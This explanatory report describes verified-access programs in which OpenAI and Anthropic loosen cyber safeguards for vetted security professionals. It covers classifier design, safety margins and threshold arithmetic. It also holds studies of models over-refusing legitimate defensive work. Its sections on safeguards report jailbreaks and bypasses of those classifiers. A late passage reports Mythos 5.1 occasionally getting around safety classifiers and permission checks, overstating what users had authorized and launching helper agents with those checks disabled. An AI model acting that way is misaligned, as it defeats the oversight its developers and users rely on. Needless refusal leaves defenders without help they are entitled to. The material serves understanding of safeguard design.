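# Verified-access programs that relax AI safeguards for security professionals

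## What cyber safeguards block and what a verified-access program is

In a verified-access program, an AI developer vets security professionals and gives those it approves a model, or a setting of a model, with fewer restrictions on hacking-related work than the public gets. These restrictions are called cyber safeguards, and they include any measure that stops or limits a model's help with hacking. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both started such programs in the first half of 2026. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's general-release models have conservative safeguards that block most cyber work. The company's reason is that the abilities a security team needs to find and fix a flaw also help an intruder to use it.

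### A request from a hospital

Suppose a hospital's security engineer suspects that a flaw in its records server might let a stranger read patients' files without logging in. A software flaw that an attacker could use is called a vulnerability, and an exploit is code or a method that uses the vulnerability to break into a system or damage it. The engineer asks an AI model to prove that the flaw can be exploited, which may mean writing a working exploit and trying it on the server.

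Defenders have good reasons to ask for this. Scanning tools and outside researchers often report more flaws than a small team can fix, and some of the reports are wrong. Somebody has to triage the reports, which means checking whether each flaw is real, new and serious. A working exploit is about the best evidence that a flaw is real. The hospital might also hire a firm to do a penetration test, in which the firm attacks the hospital's systems and lists the weaknesses it finds. The firm may use the same methods as a criminal, but it has the hospital's consent.

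The engineer's message is therefore a dual-use request, meaning that an answer would help both defenders and attackers. The engineer could use an exploit to persuade the hospital's managers to take the server offline tonight, but the same exploit would be just as useful to an extortion gang.

Developers train the model to refuse some requests, and they add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and can block them. OpenAI described both layers in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) and warned that they might interfere with legitimate security work while the company was still adjusting them.

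Under the current rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), any user can have a model review code, patch known issues and triage security alerts, but the safeguards may block validating an exploit or running a penetration test. These rules replaced Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* (July 2026), which classified blocked work more explicitly. "Prohibited use" meant activities that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware or copying out data in bulk, and the program could not lift those blocks. The hospital's request falls under "high-risk dual use", which meant work with a real defensive side, such as exploiting a vulnerability or building attack tools. Anthropic would relax those blocks for defenders who applied and qualified.

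How close the harmless and the dangerous lie can be seen in four versions of one request that Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, set side by side. Each begins by asking a model to scan a private codebase:

- for syntax errors, which contributes nothing to an attack;
- for common security flaws, a minimal contribution;
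- for common security flaws, with an exploit for any it finds, a meaningful contribution;
- for the same flaws and exploits, and then to find targets on the internet and run the exploits against them, which comes near to automating the whole attack.

The hospital's request belongs with the version that asks for an exploit, which Anthropic restricts more than the search for vulnerabilities. The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) let all users look for vulnerabilities in their own source code but warned that classifiers might interrupt exploit validation.

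### Why the wording settles so little

Even the milder request, "Find vulnerabilities in my code," is ambiguous. As OpenAI pointed out when it launched its program, it could come from someone about to patch the code or someone about to attack it. The word "my" doesn't prove that the code belongs to the user. The hospital engineer can add that they work there and have permission, but anyone else can write the same thing.

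*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) describes a case almost identical to the hospital's. A user who claims to be a security engineer at Wikipedia asks Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to test the site's login system. The tool refuses because it cannot verify the user's employer or the site's authorization. The researchers consider the refusal appropriate if the user is lying, as the user in their example is. They also concede that a model that refused every such test would soon be useless to professional security testers.

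In one study, AI models from 2024 refused security requests more often when users said they were authorized. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used 2,390 prompts from a US collegiate competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every prompt had a legitimate purpose. The three models studied refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. They refused 43.8% of prompts about system hardening (closing off ways into a machine), 34.3% of those about malware analysis, and none about log analysis. They refused 21.8% of prompts that stated the user's authorization and 11.6% of those that did not. When the researchers reworded the prompts that mentioned authorization to leave it out, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%.

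These figures are not a reliable guide to today's refusal rates, because the models are long out of date and the published percentages imply that only about one prompt in twenty mentioned authorization. The researchers' explanation is less dated. Attackers often pose as security researchers to get a model to break its rules, so a model may learn to treat the claim as a warning sign. Campbell and colleagues count this as a failure of the safeguards, but it is an understandable one, because any attacker willing to lie could get past a safeguard that simply believed such claims.

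Many defenders were still meeting high refusal rates across the leading models in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). AppSec Santa (2026), an application-security site, describes a case in which Claude Code was asked which files a worm, a program that spreads by itself, had searched and where it had sent what it stole. A policy block stopped the request, even though the worm targeted Claude Code itself.

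One option is to judge only the technical content of a request and ignore who is asking. Linder and colleagues favor this approach, after finding that three leading models refused a request under one preamble and complied under another that asked for the same actions. They would rate each request on how much of an attack the answer performs, how much harm that attack could do, how much expertise the answer contains, how much it helps defenders and how often legitimate users need it. A developer could decide much more consistently this way, but would have to give the hospital's engineer and the extortion gang the same answer.

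Judging by target has a similar drawback. Jones and colleagues propose that AI agents always refuse to attack systems in government, healthcare, the power grid and transport, because mistakes there could be catastrophic. The hospital would then get no help testing its own server. When Anthropic explained why it had not yet generally released its most capable cyber models, it said that making safeguards both strong enough and precise enough is a major challenge when the same work has helpful and destructive uses.

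That leaves information from outside the conversation, such as a passport, a company registration, an email domain or a record of past vulnerability reports. None of these proves good intent, but they are harder to fake than a sentence in a prompt, and they help the developer identify the user if something goes wrong. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving defenders better access to AI than attackers get, had already outlined such a system. The developer or an independent body would grant access after "know your customer" checks like those banks make, which might cover an organization's legal status, its internal controls and the backgrounds of particular staff.

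OpenAI openly adopted this reasoning in April 2026. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that risk depends on the user, the signals of trust around that user and the level of access, as well as the model. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the change as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses their most sensitive capabilities.

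### The three parts of a program

A verified-access program, as the term is used here, has a vetted user, a loosened safeguard and conditions on use.

Vetting begins with identity. An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organization supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work. Applicants must also be eligible. The entry level is open to security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, maintainers of open-source software and researchers with a record of reported vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic also weighs the risk that an applicant might pass the capabilities on, by choice or under compulsion, and is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military,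 intelligence or law enforcement customers.

The developer can relax or turn off a classifier for an approved account. It can also offer a restricted model, which is a model, or a version of one, available only to approved users. The choice can make a large difference. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an in-house test on advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits and bypassing logins. OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of the requests with the usual safeguards. It completed 2.0% with the outer layer of safeguards removed for approved defenders, because the model's own trained refusals were still in place. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a restricted model trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. Because the test used only advanced scenarios, the small increase from 1.5% to 2.0% doesn't show how much the looser setting helps with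 everyday defense.

Verified-access programs set conditions on use because vetting can fail. Someone else can take over an honest employee's account, and a verified professional can turn dishonest. OpenAI limits its program, now named Daybreak, to systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. By default, Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, and it limits them to work on their own organization's systems unless it approves more. It can also narrow or withdraw access. Some acts remain off limits to every member, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working) and anything the user says is meant to do harm.

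If the hospital were approved, the blocks lifted for it would depend on its access tier, since each tier in Anthropic's program has its own entry rules and lifts its own set of blocks. Anthropic says the entry tier, which covers checking whether a vulnerability is real, suits most operators of critical infrastructure. The next tier, open only to organizations, covers developing exploits and running penetration tests. Which tier the hospital needs depends on whether the engineer only has to confirm the vulnerability or has to develop an exploit for it. Neither tier would let the engineer use the model against a supplier's server without permission.

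### Arrangements that look similar

In a general release, anyone who accepts the terms can use the model, and the standard safeguards apply to everyone. A general model may be extremely good at security work and still refuse the hospital's request.

Customers can pay for early access to a product, but payment alone does not get them into a verified-access program. OpenAI tells prospective customers that a contract or purchase does not by itself guarantee entry to Daybreak. Payment may still be necessary, as Anthropic excludes users of its free plan from its program.

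Safety testing before release is more similar to verified access, since the testers are also vetted outsiders and may also get a model with reduced safeguards. But the testers are studying the model, while the hospital is studying its own server. The same model can be used for both purposes. OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, an earlier restricted model, to approved defenders, and also gave it to two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, to evaluate its hacking abilities and safeguards.

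Free credits lower the price of using a model but don't relax its safeguards, so a hospital with credits but no approval would still have requests refused. When OpenAI launched its program in February 2026, it promised $10 million in credits through a separate grant scheme. The $35 million for open-source security in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* is likewise separate from the reduced safeguards in the same announcement. A single program can offer both kinds of help. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, a $1 billion commitment from September 2026, combines subsidized access to the company's cyber models with training and technical support.

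### Chronology

- **2023 to 2025:** DARPA, the US military's research agency, runs the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for AI systems that find and patch vulnerabilities.
- **February 5, 2026:** OpenAI begins a pilot of Trusted Access for Cyber.
- **April 2026:** Anthropic starts Project Glasswing, for organizations securing critical software, and its original Cyber Verification Program, for vetted security teams.
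- **April 14, 2026:** OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber and sets out to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.
- **August 10, 2026:** OpenAI opens two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.
- **October 6, 2026:** Anthropic merges its two programs into a new Cyber Verification Program with three access tiers.
- **November 5, 2026:** OpenAI announces its newest restricted model in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

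## How developers loosen cyber safeguards for approved users

A model may be trained to refuse a request like the hospital engineer's, a classifier may block it, or the service may hand it to a weaker model. A developer can loosen each of these safeguards for approved users. It can train a version of the model that refuses less. It can switch a classifier off, make it less sensitive, or have it record suspicious requests instead of blocking them. It can also change which model answers after a block. The developer then applies the looser settings to approved accounts.

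Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, they share the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, and other areas, and gave Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners with the cyber safeguards lifted. Any difference in the hacking help the two groups can get therefore comes from the safeguards.

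### From a block to a fallback

Fable 5's cyber classifiers work in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity as it processes text, screens all traffic. Conversations it flags go to a separate language model that Anthropic trained as a classifier. The two verdicts together determine whether the conversation continues.

To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful cyber exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards) that worried it most. It then added attacks generated by its own automated systems. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, running tools over many steps, because it considers these the most likely route to widespread abuse.

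A block can come well after the first message. ExploitBench uses 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine to measure how far a model gets toward a full exploit. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns.

When the safeguards trigger, Anthropic's own apps automatically fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and notify the user. Software developers who connect their programs directly to the model get a block with a reason by default, but they can opt in to automatic fallback and choose which model takes over. At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, and argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 is far better for the user than a refusal.

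*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organizations could not fully test Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or fell back to Opus 4.8 to answer them. The fallback rate reached 100% on ProgramBench, which Anthropic lists among the model's general capability tests rather than its cyber tests.

At first, Anthropic loosened the safeguards on the weaker model, Opus 4.8, for vetted users outside the small Mythos 5 group. It recommended that they use Opus 4.8 for dual-use work, with access through the Cyber Verification Program. If approved in June, the hospital's engineer would have faced fewer blocks but would not have had access to the strongest model.

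### What lifting the classifiers changes

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards off and reported Opus 4.8's scores for comparison. The scores show the level of capability each of the two groups of users could get.

| Test | Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known vulnerability from a description (1,507 tasks) | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| ExploitBench | Progress toward a full exploit, in steps out of 16 | 10.75 | 5.56 |
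| Firefox 147 | Build a working exploit from known crashes (250 trials for Mythos 5) | 88.4% | 8.8% |

Fable 5 has no column because Anthropic's system card does not report separate cyber scores for it. Its classifiers fired so consistently on these tests that Anthropic expects it to perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8. In the launch announcement's chart, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on cyber tasks. For that chart, Anthropic ran Fable 5 in a mode that blocked answers without falling back to Opus 4.8, and nobody tried to evade the safeguards. The score of zero is correct for that setup but understates what someone using Anthropic's apps could get. That person still might not get everything in the right-hand column, because Opus 4.8 has its own default cyber safeguards.

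Opus 4.8, the fallback model, performed almost as well as Mythos 5 on CyberGym but far worse on Firefox, where it often got partway to an exploit but rarely finished one. The fallback would therefore make little difference to a defender who only needs to reproduce a described flaw, but a penetration tester would lose most of what makes Mythos 5 valuable.

The 88.4% may not hold for a real Firefox browser, because the test left out the sandbox and other defenses that surround this part of the browser. The UK AI Security Institute tested early versions of Mythos 5 on simulated networks without human defenders. The model completed an attack on a small corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, but did not complete one on an industrial control system.

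### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifier to block some requests that are probably harmless along with those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of probably harmless requests the safety margin. A wider margin lets fewer harmful requests through but blocks honest users more often. The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and expected the extra blocks to frustrate people.

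In July, Anthropic published the categories that the classifiers are meant to separate:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Hiding from antivirus software, sabotaging water or power systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests, building exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
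| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that existing tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analyzing logs, taking malware apart | Allow |

Most of what a verified-access program can usefully unlock is in the high-risk row, where a request's legitimacy depends on who is asking and what they have permission to do. Anthropic would like to let everyone use much of what is in the low-risk row, and blocks part of it only because the classifier is imprecise.

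The boundary between those two rows also moves. Anthropic treats searching for a vulnerability as high-risk if other widely available models could not find it, so the same search becomes less sensitive as those models improve.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only the harmless requests inside the margin. Anthropic's worst case is a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful work. In a public contest to break the same kind of safeguards on Opus 4.8, about 100,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak and two that worked on single tasks. However, contestants could not automate their attacks through a direct connection to the model or rewind a conversation after a block, and real attackers might do both.

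The UK AI Security Institute made faster progress against Fable 5 itself. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to take several harmful steps in a row as an agent, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long task. Another outside tester had found that Fable 5 complied with no harmful single requests under 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The institute's result suggests that a model's resistance to published jailbreaks is a poor guide to its resistance to new ones.

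### The classifier retrained in June 2026

Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended both models because of a US export-control order. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and writing code that showed how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Eight models, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had breached only the safety margin and exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but comparing Mythos 5 with weaker models is the right way to test it.

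Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the behavior in the report, even though it said the behavior gave attackers little they could not have got from a weaker model. The new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure doesn't measure how well it blocks other techniques. Anthropic said the classifier also flagged ordinary programmers' harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

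By September the company had relaxed some of its restrictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes safeguards that let every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. The safeguards still block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, the machine-readable form that customers usually receive. Anthropic reasons that defenders tend to have the source code and attackers tend not to. If the hospital bought its records software from a supplier, though, it may have only the compiled version.

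Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 blocks significantly less defensive work than Fable 5 and resists an automated attacker about as well. It still blocks more of this work than Claude Opus 5 does, because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for the more capable model. Mythos 5.1 built working exploits in 98.0% of the Firefox trials, so a harmful request that gets past the safeguards could now do somewhat more damage.

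### Why approved users can have a different threshold

The best threshold for blocking requests depends on who is asking, as an invented example shows. Suppose a classifier scores each security request from 0 to 100 by how dangerous it looks, and blocks everything above a threshold. Harmless requests score 30 on average and harmful ones score 70. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, so they overlap.

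Suppose 100,000 public accounts and 100,000 approved accounts each send one request. Among the public accounts, 1,000 are malicious and send a harmful request, but vetting has cut that number to 10 among the approved accounts.

| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Public: false blocks / misses | Approved: false blocks / misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 25,000 / 23 | 25,200 / 0.2 |
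| 50 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9,000 / 91 | 9,100 / 0.9 |
| 60 | 2.3% | 25.2% | 2,300 / 252 | 2,300 / 2.5 |
| 75 | 0.1% | 63.1% | 130 / 631 | 130 / 6.3 |
| Classifier off | 0% | 100% | 0 / 1,000 | 0 / 10 |

Widening the safety margin here means lowering the threshold from 50 to 40. In the public group, this stops 68 more harmful requests but also blocks about 16,000 more harmless ones. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much damage a harmful request would do if it got through.

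If one missed harmful request does as much damage as 100 false blocks, a threshold of 50 gives the lowest total damage in the table for the public, equal to about 18,000 false blocks. For approved users, the same threshold gives damage equal to about 9,200 false blocks, nearly all of it from blocking honest people. Raising the threshold to 75 reduces this to about 770. Turning the classifier off gives 1,000, only slightly worse than a threshold of 75.

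The best threshold is the score at which the expected harm from letting a request through just equals the expected cost of blocking it. With these curves it works out as

$$t = 50 + 5.6 \ln\left(\frac{h}{c}\right)$$

where *h* is the number of harmless requests for every harmful one, and *c* is the number of false blocks that one miss is worth. For the public, *h* is 99 and *c* is 100, which gives a threshold of about 50. For approved users, *h* is 9,999 and the threshold rises to about 76. If vetting worked less well and let in 100 malicious accounts instead of 10, it would be about 63.

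The best threshold also depends heavily on *c*, because approved users may get a model that can do far more damage than the public one. If a miss among these users were as bad as 10,000 false blocks, the best threshold would drop back to 50, and the developer would have no reason to loosen the safeguards. Vetting justifies looser safeguards only if it cuts the share of malicious users by a larger factor than the stronger model raises the harm each of them can do.

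The example overstates how well the safeguard works because it assumes each malicious user tries only once. Someone who could reword a request ten times, with an independent chance of success each time, would have a 62% chance of getting through at least once at a threshold of 50, and a 21% chance at a threshold of 40. Anthropic ran a more realistic test, in which an automated attacker had up to 400 turns and could rewind each time it was blocked. The attacker completed 57% of a set of mostly simple hacking tasks on Opus 4.8 with that model's default safeguards, and 5% on Fable 5.

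A developer can also reduce both kinds of error by building a better classifier. If retraining moved the two averages in the example from 40 points apart to 50, a threshold midway between them would block 4.8% of harmless requests and miss 4.8% of harmful ones, about half the error rates at the old midpoint. Fable 5.1 looks like an improvement of this kind, since it has fewer false blocks and similar resistance to attack. Retraining can also stop one technique but block more harmless requests, as it did in June.

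### Recording instead of blocking

A classifier can score an approved user's exchanges and log the high-scoring ones for later review instead of blocking them. IT Brief, a technology news site, described Anthropic as sorting cyber prompts to Fable 5 into those to allow, monitor or block. Anthropic lists offline monitoring as a layer on top of its classifiers. It is unclear how often monitoring replaces a block for approved users.

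Both companies tie looser settings to their ability to see what users are doing. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention for all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar strength, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI warned that customers of GPT-5.4-Cyber, its restricted model from April 2026, might face limits if they used zero data retention, which leaves OpenAI with little view of their activity. It had the same concern about customers who reach the model through another company's platform.

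Monitoring works much better against misuse that takes a long time. If a criminal needs weeks of help to break into a hospital, a reviewer has time to notice and close the account, but when a single working exploit is enough, the logs are useful mainly for identifying who asked for it.

### Training a version that refuses less

Changing a classifier doesn't affect refusals that come from the model's own training. To remove those, a developer has to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-5.4 to make GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses legitimate security work less often. It can also analyze compiled programs for malware and vulnerabilities without their source code, which goes beyond permission to do what the ordinary model already did. The hospital would need this kind of help with software it had bought.

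Its successor was a purer case of permissiveness. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to beat the general GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difference with a published vulnerability in React, a toolkit for building websites:

- The general GPT-5.5, asked for a working exploit, refused or offered defensive alternatives, such as a tool that checks which version is installed.
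- GPT-5.5 with fewer classifier refusals, the setting for most approved users, wrote the exploit along with a vulnerable practice server to run it on. Asked to try it on a live system, it declined and suggested safer checks.
- GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a procedure for attacking the live system and tried it successfully on a test service.

OpenAI chose these examples to explain its product, so they show which requests it intended the models to accept or refuse, not how reliably the models do so. The results of its later test of GPT-5.6 are consistent with the examples, though, since only the version trained to refuse less completed most of the advanced requests.

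Mythos 5 did not need a separate version of this kind. With the classifiers off, the same weights the public uses produced a Firefox exploit in most trials. The companies' tests differ too much to compare the percentages, but they suggest that Anthropic put more of its cyber blocking outside the model and OpenAI put more of it inside. Keeping it outside let Anthropic build and deploy its new classifier in under three weeks in June without releasing a different Fable 5. It also lets Anthropic lift one set of safeguards while leaving another in place. For example, the company planned to give approved biologists a Fable 5 with the biology safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards still on.

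### Tying the settings to an account

In June, lifting the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's strongest model was close to all or nothing, because it depended on whether a partner had Mythos 5. Access tiers introduced in October allowed finer settings. Approved users can still run into refusals and blocks on work their tier permits, which Anthropic says it is still reducing.

Approval often has no effect until an administrator assigns the looser settings to a workspace, which is a separate area within an organization's account, or to a staff role, depending on the product. Anthropic doesn't allow them in an organization's default workspace. The hospital could therefore give its security team a workspace with fewer blocks while its web developers kept the standard safeguards. It could not do this on the smaller Team plan, where the settings apply to every user.

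A security practitioner described an earlier version of the process in the blog post *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. Claude Code blocked a request and displayed a link for requesting an adjustment through the Cyber Verification Program. It also suggested manually switching to an older Claude model if the refusals continued. The practitioner received approval for dual-use work a few days later.

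An approved account doesn't establish that its user has permission to attack a particular server. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization it cannot verify. Honest penetration testers therefore spend less time justifying legitimate requests, but approved users who lie about their targets can also get help more easily.

In principle, a developer could train one model to relax its safeguards when a marker of approval appears in a part of the input that users cannot write to. The developer would then not need to maintain a separate permissive version. However, the marker would act as a kind of password, and the model would have to apply it correctly in every conversation, including long ones in which it is persistently working to finish a task.

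Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 gives some reason to doubt that a model would always do so. In rare cases, the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These cases, along with some in which it launched helper agents with permission checks disabled, made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. In every case, the model was trying to complete the user's task. They are still a good reason to keep the record of who has approval outside the model, where neither the user nor the model can change it by argument.

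## Restricted models given to invited organizations

A developer can approve accounts by application or by invitation. With applications, it publishes who is eligible, candidates submit a form, and it accepts or rejects them. With invitations, it decides which organizations should have a restricted model and contacts them itself, so an organization that isn't contacted may not know whether the developer considered it.

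A developer reviews applications mainly to decide whether it can trust the applicants. When it chooses which organizations to invite, it first considers how much good each would do with the model, then checks whether the organization is trustworthy. It can therefore leave out a trustworthy organization because that organization's software isn't important enough.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best-documented invitation program. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) describes it as "invite-only", but organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. Anthropic also directed open-source maintainers to apply through a separate program, Claude for Open Source.

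### The launch in April 2026

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the program on April 7, 2026, together with the model it was built around, Claude Mythos Preview. The model was general-purpose, and its hacking ability came from its skill at coding and reasoning. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it.

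Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It said it first had to develop safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and it intended to try new ones on a less capable Opus model. Until those safeguards were ready, it limited the risk by restricting who had access to Mythos Preview.

The announcement names eleven outside partners:

- **Technology and security companies:** Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks
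- **Bank:** JPMorganChase
- **Nonprofit:** the Linux Foundation, which supports the Linux operating system and many other open-source projects

All eleven are headquartered in the United States. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them in the announcement. This brought the number of initial participants to about 50. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

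Anthropic expected members to look for vulnerabilities in their own code, test compiled programs without seeing the source, secure laptops and other devices, and run penetration tests. They could also scan open-source software they did not own. Fable 5's classifiers would later block several of these tasks. In return, partners were to share information and good practice with each other as far as they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

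Once members had used up the credits Anthropic provided, they paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, often short words or parts of longer ones. A scan that read 10 million tokens of code and notes and wrote 1 million tokens of analysis would cost $250 for the reading and $125 for the writing, or $375 in all. A large company could easily afford that for one program, but repeated scans of thousands of programs would be expensive. Members could use the model through Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

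### The expansion in June 2026

On June 2, Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. The new group covered sectors with little representation in the first, including power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many of the new members were vendors, meaning companies or nonprofits that maintain code that many other organizations depend on.

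Anthropic's announcement did not name the new members, but some became public. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access. A week later BT, the British telecoms company, became the first UK firm to join publicly, though others may have joined without saying so (Hale, *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing*, 2026).

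Each new organization that was invited had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, and the announcement did not specify those requirements. According to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*, ENISA had received an invitation but learned in mid-June that access was no longer possible. By then the US government had restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models.

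### Who fits the selection rule

Anthropic said it chose the June group because a successful attack on any partner's codebase could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, with serious consequences for national and global security.

The 100 million figure describes most of the members, so it is not a minimum for entry. Anthropic did not explain how it made the estimates or what counts as being affected. Someone who can't log in to a website for an afternoon and someone whose hospital loses its records might count equally. The figure still indicates the scale Anthropic had in mind. No EU country has 100 million inhabitants, so a company that supplied water or power to only one of them could not reach the figure by counting its customers.

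A vendor can reach the rule's threshold much more easily, because a flaw in one product may expose every organization that uses it. The rule therefore tends to favor whoever maintains the shared code over the organizations that run it.

#### A regional hospital

Suppose the hospital from the earlier example serves 500,000 people. An attack on it could be catastrophic for its patients, but would affect one two-hundredth as many people as Anthropic estimated for an attack on most partners. The hospital also writes little software that others use. Anthropic would almost certainly not invite it, even though healthcare was one of the sectors the company added in June.

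A company that makes hospital records software might be given access to Mythos. If hospitals in several countries use its product and together serve 100 million people, it is the kind of vendor the June announcement describes. The company could use Mythos to find a flaw that lets strangers read patients' files, then send every customer a patch. A hospital that installed the patch would benefit without using the model itself.

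Scanning the supplier's source code would not reveal a weakness the hospital created itself, such as an old test account left open on the server. To find that, the hospital's engineer would need help with the hospital's own system. In August, Anthropic said the fastest way to reach teams defending hospitals and utilities was to build Mythos into the security products they already use. It reserved further Glasswing invitations for organizations that protect critically important infrastructure and could meet strict security controls.

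#### A lone maintainer

Suppose one person maintains a small library of reusable code that thousands of apps use to open image files. A serious flaw in it could easily affect more than 100 million people. This person has a far stronger claim than the hospital if only consequences count.

Anthropic designed the program for organizations, and a company with a security department can meet the security requirements more easily than a volunteer maintainer working alone. Maintainers could still apply through a separate route, and Anthropic offered some of them access through the Linux Foundation. In June, it listed maintainers of critical open-source software among its priorities for the next expansion.

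One maintainer's experience of that offer is public. Daniel Stenberg founded curl, a tool and library for transferring data over networks, and is still a lead developer. A team maintains the project, but no company owns it and no umbrella organization backs it. The project estimates that curl has 20 to 30 billion installations. It seems as strong a candidate as any under Anthropic's rule.

Stenberg's blog post *curl up 2026 summary* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) says that representatives of Alpha-Omega, the Linux Foundation project handling the offers, contacted him about access to Mythos. He accepted and signed a contract, but for weeks he heard only that there was a minor problem somewhere. Eventually they offered to have someone who already had access scan curl and send him a report, which arrived on May 6. The curl team confirmed one low-severity vulnerability from it.

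Stenberg did not much mind the change of plan, because he had little time to experiment with prompts anyway. By late May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and he was spending most of his working time on them. Help from another person may be more useful to a maintainer in that position than direct access to a model that finds still more problems.

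Even a project that clearly fitted the rule, had an offer and had signed the contract could end up without the model, though one case isn't enough to tell how often offers stalled. In the autumn, curl found it much easier to get just the findings, without access to the model. One of its maintainers asked to join Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that scans open-source projects and sends them the results. The first report came within about two weeks, according to daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

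#### The limits of choosing by hand

In June, Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. It had added about 150 organizations in the eight weeks since the launch. At that rate, reaching 100,000 would take about a century.

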